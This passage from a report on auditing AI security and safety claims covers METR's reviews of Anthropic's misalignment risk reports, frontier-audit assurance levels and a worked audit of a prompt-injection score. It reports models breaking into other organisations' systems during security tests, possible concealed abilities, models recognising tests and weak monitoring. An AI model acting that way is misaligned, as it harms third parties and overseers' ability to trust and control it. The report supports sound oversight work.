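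Customers who acted in good faith could still be harmed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies relying on flawed certifications may bear the legal liability themselves. They may also have neglected real weaknesses because they believed an auditor had looked for them.

The AICPA already required other accountants to review each participating audit firm's work, but only once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 it told these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, explains that reviewers who see warning signs should often compare about five examinations, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and test procedures.

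Reviewing five files is enough to catch a firm that copies every report, because any two will match. It is less likely to catch occasional bad work. If one in ten of a firm's examinations were seriously deficient, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only about 41 per cent of the time. Reviewers also check the files after customers have relied on the reports, whereas a Common Criteria authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

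### Composite scores that count certificates

A flawed certificate can also distort a composite score. Cloudflare (2025), which sells internet security services, announced two scores for AI applications, each out of 5. One covers the application and the company behind it, and the other covers risks specific to generative AI.

| Component of the generative AI score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | 1 |
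| Access only through a login or a protected key | 1 |
| A published model card, which describes the model and its limits | 1 |
| No training on users' prompts unless they opt in | 2 |

Cloudflare uses only public documents and gives no points for anything a company has not published. Software collects and assesses the documents, and human analysts review the result. Most components have simple answers and the points are public, so an outsider can check a Cloudflare score much more easily than an F5 score. Two assessors would probably agree on most components.

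The score is much less valid as a measure of security. Cloudflare deliberately avoids large-scale attack testing because it considers such tests hard to run consistently, so no component measures resistance to prompt injection. An application that followed every injected instruction could still score 5 out of 5 if it had the right certificate, login system, model card and training policy.

In Cloudflare's first published results, ChatGPT Enterprise scored 4 for generative AI. The published rules suggest that the missing point was for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If so, getting certified would have raised the score to 5 without any change to the model. Certification may reflect useful improvements in how a company manages AI, but the extra point doesn't show that attacks have become less likely to succeed.

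Certificates also count toward the application score, apparently for 1.2 of the 5 points. Offering multi-factor authentication is worth 0.2. A company gets 0.8 if it is publicly traded or has raised more than $300 million, but 0.2 if it has raised less than $100 million. A small company with strong safeguards could therefore score below a large one with weaker safeguards, partly because it has less money to spend on certificates.

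Cloudflare plans to let customers block applications automatically based on their scores. This would give vendors a stronger reason to get certificates, but also to choose the fastest and cheapest auditor, because Cloudflare's published rule for ISO/IEC 42001 gives the same point regardless of who did the audit or how much of the company it covered. Cloudflare could make the point more meaningful by awarding it only when the certificate is current, comes from an accredited body and covers the application being scored.

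## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

A company that buys an AI agent with an AIUC-1 certificate still depends on the developer that trained the underlying model. The certificate doesn't cover how that developer protects the model from theft, or how it monitors the versions its own staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine these practices using information that developers don't publish.

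The paper's contributors come from more than 25 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1. Some of these organisations could carry out such audits or gain business from them. The paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### What the auditors would examine

The proposal covers companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. It concentrates on companies that keep their models' weights private. (Here "weights" means the numbers a model learns in training, not the shares in a composite score.)

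Auditors would check specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do harm before it is released. For example, if a developer's engineers let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's network, an outsider who tested only the public models would not find out. The auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management decisions as well as software.

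They would also have the audit report state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and a conclusion would lapse when one of its assumptions failed. Otherwise, a conclusion about a model could become misleading within days if the developer changed the model. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would track whatever changes faster.

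### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasibility, as the paper judged it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at more company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
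| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels require deeper access. Depending on the audit's scope, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions.

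Suppose a developer claims that it tested every model for dangerous abilities before its staff began using it. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's test reports and repeat a few tests. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the testers and choose which records to see. At AAL-3, the auditor might compare the list of tested models with records of all large training runs to find any that were left out. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that would expose the company even if it had falsified those records as well. Part of that evidence could be technical proof of which tests ran on which model.

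The level describes how strong the evidence is, as a Common Criteria assurance level does, not how safe or secure the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer protects its models badly, while an AAL-1 audit of a competitor finds no serious problems. A composite score that awarded points for the level would give the first developer more points despite its worse result, because it would reward letting the auditors in regardless of what they found.

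### Safeguards for secrets and for independence

Developers have good reason to withhold some information from the public, since a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material without revealing it. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

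To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions.

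Being paid by the developer also threatens an auditor's independence, because the auditor depends on the developer's fees, as private CMMC assessors depend on contractors' fees. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of this and other ways to fund audits, and want the alternatives explored urgently. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, a stronger sanction than the AICPA's advice to its peer reviewers.

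### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from its models. In October 2026, it published a review of one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). That section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that a model with aims its developer did not intend could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low". It had rated it "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

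Anthropic supports the rating with eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Three concern misalignment itself, including a claim that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist undetected. Two concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The remaining two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have deliberately made a model misaligned.

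The claims work as separate lines of defence, so the overall risk can be low even if one is wrong. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, including material that Anthropic withheld from the public, but no other evidence from the company. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They judged a written argument about one kind of risk, so their review is not a security score or a test of how well Anthropic's systems resist attack. Under the auditing proposal, a review that relies so heavily on the company's own account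 would reach AAL-1 at best.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

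A calculation with invented numbers shows why that last doubt matters. Suppose an outsider is initially 90 per cent sure that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's method gives a "low" result 95 per cent of the time when the risk really is low.

| Chance that the method reports "low" when the risk is high | Outsider's confidence after a "low" report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 60% | 93% |

With the weaker method, the report raises the outsider's confidence in the rating by only 3 percentage points. The rating may well be correct, but most of the reason to believe it has to come from something other than the report.

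For METR, that other reason was the models' limited capabilities, which will support the rating less as Anthropic trains better models. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with the rating might expect a "low" rating next year to be equally reliable. The conclusion would have been more likely to hold after the next improvement in the models if METR had relied mainly on the safeguards.

Access to the internal version also changed METR's view of the safeguards. The withheld material included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have known it. METR's readers now know that the redactions made the monitoring look stronger, but they still have to trust METR about how much.

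Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company, but Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators more access than this team had.

METR had already judged a conclusion separately from its supporting evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that a catastrophe was very unlikely to result from its models automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because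 its own tests of the model supported it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

### More access, and more that readers can't see

The October team saw less than METR had seen in some earlier reviews. For a review in October 2025, METR obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. For another in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version of a report and received answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

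In November 2026 METR published a much deeper examination of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private version of its report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models available in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

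Readers can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is a useful safeguard because readers at least know what is missing.

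It doesn't solve the problem, though. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence but can't see it. METR published its October review without redactions after seeing little beyond the report, whereas in November it saw far more and could show readers only part of it.

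Preparing files for an outside reviewer can expose a developer's mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of its models' actions), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company noticed a set of transcripts its search had missed while assembling files for METR in August, and that these contained a fourth incident.

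The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. If they were a random sample of such incidents, the search could still miss up to about half of them, by the 95 per cent standard used earlier for tests with no failures. An outside auditor would want to plant artificial incidents in the transcripts and count how many the search found. The auditor would also need to know whether the 481 million transcripts were the complete set, since the first search had failed by leaving files out.

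### Which laws require an outside check

All of these reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The other main laws either rely on developers' own statements or let a public authority decide when to examine a developer.

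| Law | What the developer must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
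| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Compulsory |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Keep technical documents; for the most capable models, also test the model and reduce serious risks | The European Commission may evaluate a model, but has no duty to do so every year |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law still makes developers' statements somewhat more credible, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. AI developers are therefore in roughly the same position as defence contractors who score themselves, though SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

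The Commission's powers go further than any voluntary arrangement. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough. Developers can't veto these evaluations the way Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry them out, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

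Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions, including one for a developer that searches early enough and still can't find a suitable evaluator.

How much the Illinois audits establish will depend on their criteria and on what the auditors can see. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with precise commitments, and developers could receive clean reports without anyone having tested their safeguards.

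### Objections to relying on outside audits

**Too few people can do these audits.** *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff to oversee a company of Anthropic's size. Auditors need to understand model training, computer security and company management, and developers compete to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in different specialities and letting several organisations share an audit. This shortage should be easier to manage than the one in the Pentagon's programme, because there are only a few frontier developers. But each audit is much harder, and adding inexperienced auditors to meet a legal deadline would produce the superficial checking that customers accuse some SOC 2 firms of.

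**Auditors could leak secrets.** An auditor who works with several developers would be an attractive target for spies, and might accidentally carry ideas from one company to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under strict terms. METR's SOC 2 report on its evaluation platform is a modest example of an auditor having its own security examined. The risk is manageable, but the usual way to manage it is to publish less, which makes the auditor's reasoning harder to check.

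**The audited company can influence the auditor.** Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the standard of independence the law sets for accountants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw that access at any time.

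METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge of capture, since a reviewer trying to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have called its report "far from adequate". But we can't tell from them what METR might have written if it had no access to lose. Disclosure and waiting periods would help with personal ties, but only a law can stop a developer from dismissing a critical auditor or denying it access. The Illinois audits will therefore need both a legal mandate and rules on who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor.

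**A favourable audit may give false comfort.** Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims. The science of whether AI could escape human control is young and has no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies' claims are too general to confirm or refute cleanly. An auditor who certified such a claim would make it seem more precise than it is.

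Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Developers could also learn from methods that their competitors seldom share privately. Anthropic's redactions in November show how difficult it would be to publish the most important evidence.

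The auditing proposal would partly address this by having auditors state the level of assurance, their reasons and the conditions under which each conclusion holds. METR did much of this in October, and readers of its review will be less reassured than people who have seen only Anthropic's "low" rating. However, the review doesn't help people who see only a headline that METR agreed.

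## What an independent audit of a composite score would require

METR had few settled methods to follow when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. An auditor of a composite security score could at least follow an established standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers assurance on claims other than past financial results. The standard was not written for AI, so the auditor has to work out how its general rules apply.

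Suppose a company sells an AI email assistant and scores it 85 on the invented index with four equally weighted components.

| Component | What the company counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt integrity | 950 of 1,000 prompt injections failed | 95 |
| Supply-chain health | 190 of 200 parts had a known origin and a valid signature | 95 |
| Access control | The assistant needed 40 of its 50 permissions | 80 |
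| Monitoring | Staff noticed 14 of 20 staged attacks within an hour | 70 |
| Composite score | Mean of the four | 85 |

The company wants to print "independently assured" next to the 85.

### Deciding whether to accept the work

The auditor must be independent and competent, and must expect to get enough evidence. The subject must be something that people can measure consistently, and the criteria must be suitable and available to readers. The audit must also have a rational purpose. If any of these conditions isn't met and the company can't fix the problem, the auditor must decline the audit unless a law requires it.

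An auditor would need to see the company's 1,000 prompt injections and the assistant's replies. If the company refuses, the auditor could check little more than the arithmetic and should decline the audit. A confidentiality agreement would keep the attacks secret from everyone else.

Assessing the purpose of the audit takes more judgement. The IAASB tells auditors to consider who chose the criteria, how much room the criteria leave for bias, and whether the client might use the auditor's name inappropriately. A seller that designed its own index and wants a badge for its website raises all three concerns. The auditor has a much stronger case for accepting the work if large customers helped to write the index and will receive the full audit report.

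### Five tests of the criteria

Auditors can presume that criteria are suitable if they meet readers' needs and come from either a law or recognised experts who followed a transparent process. The invented index's criteria come from neither, so the auditor has to apply the standard's five tests directly.

| Test | "Prompt integrity: 95" | "Supply-chain health: 95" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result helps readers decide | Only if the attacks resemble those that buyers expect | Only partly, since a signed part can still contain malicious code |
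| Completeness: it omits nothing likely to affect the decision | Omits what the 50 successful attacks achieved | Omits which ten parts failed, and one could be the language model |
| Reliability: different assessors get reasonably consistent results | "Integrity" could mean few successful attacks, or output that changes little under attack | One assessor could count a software package as one part, another as 100 |
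| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | The company could choose attacks that its filters already block | The company could split signed software into many parts to raise the percentage |
| Understandability: readers can understand the result | Some will think the assistant is 95 per cent secure | Some will think "health" means free of flaws |

Neither claim passes as it stands. The completeness requirement also gives an auditor a strong reason to refuse an opinion on System A's total of 75 alone, because a buyer would want to know that one component scored 15. The standard prohibits specially designed criteria that would mislead readers, so the auditor could insist that the company publish every component score beside the total.

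Passing all five tests would not make a score valid. The relevance test requires only that the result help readers make decisions, and a clearly described attack test can do that even if nobody has compared its results with real breaches.

### Rewriting the claims

The company could make its prompt-integrity claim checkable by writing:

> On 1 December 2026 we sent 1,000 prompt injections, drawn at random from test set 7, once each to version 4.2 of the assistant. The assistant carried out 50 of the injected instructions, fully or in part. Its score for attacks from that set is therefore 95.0, with a margin of error of 1.4 points.

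The number of attempts can change the score a lot. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried each injection ten times would succeed with about 40 per cent of them, and the score would be 60. The real drop would probably be smaller, because repeats of the same injection are not independent. The company would have to run the test with repeated attempts to measure it.

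For the supply chain, it could write:

> On 1 December 2026, version 4.2 had 200 parts, counted by the rules in annex B. For 190 of them we had a record of the source and a valid signature. Annex C lists the other ten.

This claim has no sampling error because the company counted every part, but it could still be wrong if the list of parts is incomplete.

The composite score also needs a margin of error. The monitoring score is based on only 20 staged attacks, so its margin is roughly 20 points, which adds about 5 points of uncertainty to the composite score of 85. Running another 80 staged attacks would cut that uncertainty by more than half, while another 1,000 prompt injections would barely reduce it.

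### Carrying out the audit

The auditor fixes the boundary of the system by recording the exact model, instructions, filters, tools and permissions that make up version 4.2. All four scores must apply to this system. If the company ran its prompt injections on a test copy that couldn't send email, but assessed permissions on the live assistant, the 85 combines results from two different systems and isn't valid for either.

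**The auditor has to decide what size of error matters.** Suppose the limit is 2 points for any component score or the total. One wrong result changes the monitoring score by 5 points, so the auditor has to check all 20 staged attacks, comparing the time of each attack with the time of the first alert. A sample is enough for prompt integrity, where one wrong result changes the score by only 0.1 points.

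An auditor would need to trace the scores to evidence. For prompt integrity, a person could regrade all 50 recorded successes and a random 150 of the 950 recorded failures. If the sample contains no mistakes, up to about 2 per cent of the recorded failures, or 19 attacks, could still be successes. That would lower the score to 93.1, just within the limit.

For the supply chain, the auditor can check every signature with a script and read all 190 records of origin. The auditor also has to pick files from the live system and look for them on the company's list, in case the list is incomplete. For access control, the auditor reads the permissions from the live system, then removes a sample of them to see whether the assistant can still do its job.

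Under the standard, the auditor obtains a written statement from the company that it has disclosed everything relevant. The auditor should also search the system's logs for unpublished test runs. A company that ran the monitoring exercise five times and published only the best result would gain about 12 points on average by luck. Doing the same with a test of 1,000 prompt injections would gain it less than 1 point.

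**Rerunning some attacks** would help the auditor check that the company's records came from version 4.2. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, 200 reruns should produce about ten successes, usually between 4 and 16. Thirty successes would suggest that the company tested a different version or altered its records, but 13 could easily be due to chance.

More exact comparisons are possible with several methods, such as *DiFR* (2025), that check a model's output despite random variation between runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such methods need the model's weights, the full input and the random seed. Customers of a closed model never have these, but its developer could give them to an auditor.

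The auditor could hire specialists to attack the assistant for a week, after checking their competence and independence. If they found an injection that works seven times in ten, the score of 95 would still be correct, because the claim covers only test set 7. The auditor can report the injection separately. But if it shows that the test set leaves out a common type of attack, the criteria may be misleading, and the auditor may have to qualify the conclusion or withdraw from the audit.

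**The auditor recalculates the total and varies the weights.** The auditor also adds up any uncorrected errors, since several small ones can together exceed the limit. In the RiskRubric example, changing each weight by up to a quarter gives totals from 82.5 to 87.5. All of these meet a buyer's minimum of 80, but if the minimum is 85, the choice of weights can decide whether the system passes.

**The criteria need to state when the conclusion expires**, because the standard doesn't require auditors to keep testing after they sign, although they must respond if facts emerge that would have changed the report. A new model, filter, tool or set of instructions should end the prompt-integrity conclusion immediately, and a new software package should at least require an updated parts list. The conclusion should also have a maximum age, such as three months, because new attacks can appear even when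 the system hasn't changed.

### What level of assurance each step can support

| Work | Assurance it can support |
|---|---|
| Recalculating the 85 and checking every signature | Reasonable |
| Regrading a large enough sample of attacks and rerunning some | Reasonable, for the stated test only |
| Comparing permissions and alert times with live records | Reasonable |
| Interviewing staff, reading policies and looking for unusual figures | Limited |
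| Commissioning new attacks | None about security in general, but useful separate findings |
| Varying the weights | None about whether the weights are right |

An auditor can give separate conclusions on different components, at different levels of assurance. But the IAASB does not let an auditor switch from reasonable to limited assurance because the evidence for reasonable assurance is unavailable.

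Suppose the developer refuses to show its records for six parts (the language model and five datasets), so the auditor cannot confirm their origin. If all six failed, supply-chain health would fall from 95 to 92, and that three-point drop is over the limit. The auditor would then have to give either a qualified conclusion, which approves the score "except for" those parts, or no conclusion.

The composite score would fall only from 85 to 84.25. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance on the score of 85 even if no one had checked where the language model came from. This is possible because the index counts the model as one part in 200. Auditing cannot correct that weighting, but the auditor can insist that the company name the six parts next to the score.

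### A comparison with greenhouse gas figures

Auditors already face similar problems with companies' greenhouse gas emissions. ISO 14064-3, an international standard for verifying emissions, takes much of its approach to assurance from ISAE 3000, according to an ISO working group's statement in papers from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). The newer ISSA 5000 covers emissions and other sustainability information. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) says the standard allows limited or reasonable assurance under any suitable reporting framework. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

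A company's emissions total is also a composite. The company converts each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide and adds the results. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because scientists have estimated how much each gas warms the planet over a century. For the security score, nobody has established how many points of monitoring make up for one point of prompt integrity. An auditor can confirm that the score uses equal weights, but has no similar research to check them against.

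Emissions auditors also depend on information from suppliers that their client doesn't control. According to a paper from the XRB, this difficulty does not reduce the auditor's duty to get enough evidence, and missing evidence may lead auditors to issue modified conclusions more often. The same reasoning applies when a developer won't show where its model came from.

Security scores are harder to use than emissions figures because buyers want to predict how a system will withstand future attacks. Last year's emissions and the result of an attack test on 1 December both stay the same after an audit, but future attacks may differ from those in the test.

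### Secure hardware that signs a test result

Part of the audit could rely on a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so the computer's operator can't read it. The processor can sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software inside. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test AI models. The auditor loads encrypted test code and prompts, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, code and prompts to the result. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, customers can also get signed evidence that a reply came from the tested model.

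The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, without graphics processors (GPUs), which run AI models much faster. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU, and was about 110 times slower. The paper's summary gives a cost multiple of 21.7, which matches its figure for the same kind of processor without an enclave. Because memory was limited, the team had to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is not quite the model a company would normally run.

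Newer hardware removes most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of protected GPUs at under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost zero for a 70-billion-parameter model. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the protection as limited to one GPU at a time, but by August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

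In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret safety prompts from MLCommons inside a protected GPU. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. F5 could use a similar arrangement to test closed models without revealing its attacks to their developers.

Each side also had to trust code that the other wanted to hide. The proposed solution restricts hidden code to approved functions that cannot send data out. In the pilot, Gemini depended on some of Google's private code, so the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect all the code or restrict the private part to approved functions. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. An independent auditor would want someone else to provide at least the signing and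 verification service.

The evaluators themselves graded the model's replies, outside the enclave. A signature on the replies would not show that the grades were correct, so an auditor would still need to regrade a sample.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing some of the inputs. Unlike an enclave, it does not require anyone to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test results in four steps:

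1. The company converts the model into a set of equations and publishes a fingerprint of its weights.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way.
3. For each output, it generates a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it from that question.
4. It publishes the proofs with the result, or combines them into one proof of the overall score that keeps the individual outputs private.

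Anyone can then check the result without seeing the weights. A customer can later challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the same model.

Early proofs took too long to be practical. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds and covered one token. At that rate, proving 100-token replies to 1,000 prompt injections would have taken one machine almost nine years.

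By November 2026, researchers could prove results for useful models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters and hides its weights. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same input. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test, but not to show whether an assistant agreed to forward an inbox. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard.

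Sable checks the whole reply. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 prompt injections of the same length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them, or 19 such audits, would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

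Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware. In one set of texts, the most likely token in Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model differed from the original's at 13.7 per cent of positions, so an injection that fails against this version might work against the original. The proof would apply directly to the model customers use only if the company served them the whole-number version.

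Song proposes checking random samples of the normal calculation instead. This avoids the substitute model, but at the default settings a company could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. Changing a few words could turn a successful attack into a refusal. Lowering that share to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as much proving work, and replacing 10 per cent of the tokens might still be enough to change a test result.

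An AI agent takes many steps and uses outside tools, so a proof of one reply covers only part of an attack on the agent. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) generated a proof of a complete run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds and checked it in 0.28 seconds.

Enclaves and proofs can show that a company calculated a result as stated, but not that it chose a good test. A company could try 1,000 versions of an attack that its filter already blocks and publish a valid proof of a perfect score. It could also run many tests, get a valid proof for each, and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one AI developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

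These methods also help much less with the other three components, so an auditor would still have to check things like alert times and the list of parts separately.

### Two specimen conclusions

IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) gives auditors of sustainability reports model wording for both levels of assurance. No equivalent seems to exist for AI security scores. If the audit found no errors above the limit, but could not confirm the origin of the six parts, an auditor could sign this:

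> In our opinion, the company prepared the composite score of 85 and its four component scores for version 4.2 of the assistant, in all material respects, in accordance with version 2 of the index, except for the effect on supply-chain health of six parts whose origin we could not confirm. Annex C names these parts, which include the language model. The prompt-integrity score of 95 is based on one attempt at each of 1,000 attacks from test set 7 on 1 December 2026. We give no opinion on other attacks, later versions, or whether the index is a good measure of security.

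An auditor could not sign this:

> In our opinion, the assistant is 85 per cent secure, and 95 per cent of prompt injection attacks against it will fail.

The first half of the sentence contains no criteria, and the second half is a prediction about the result of attacks that nobody has tried yet. Limited assurance would not help, because under the standard a subject unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance.
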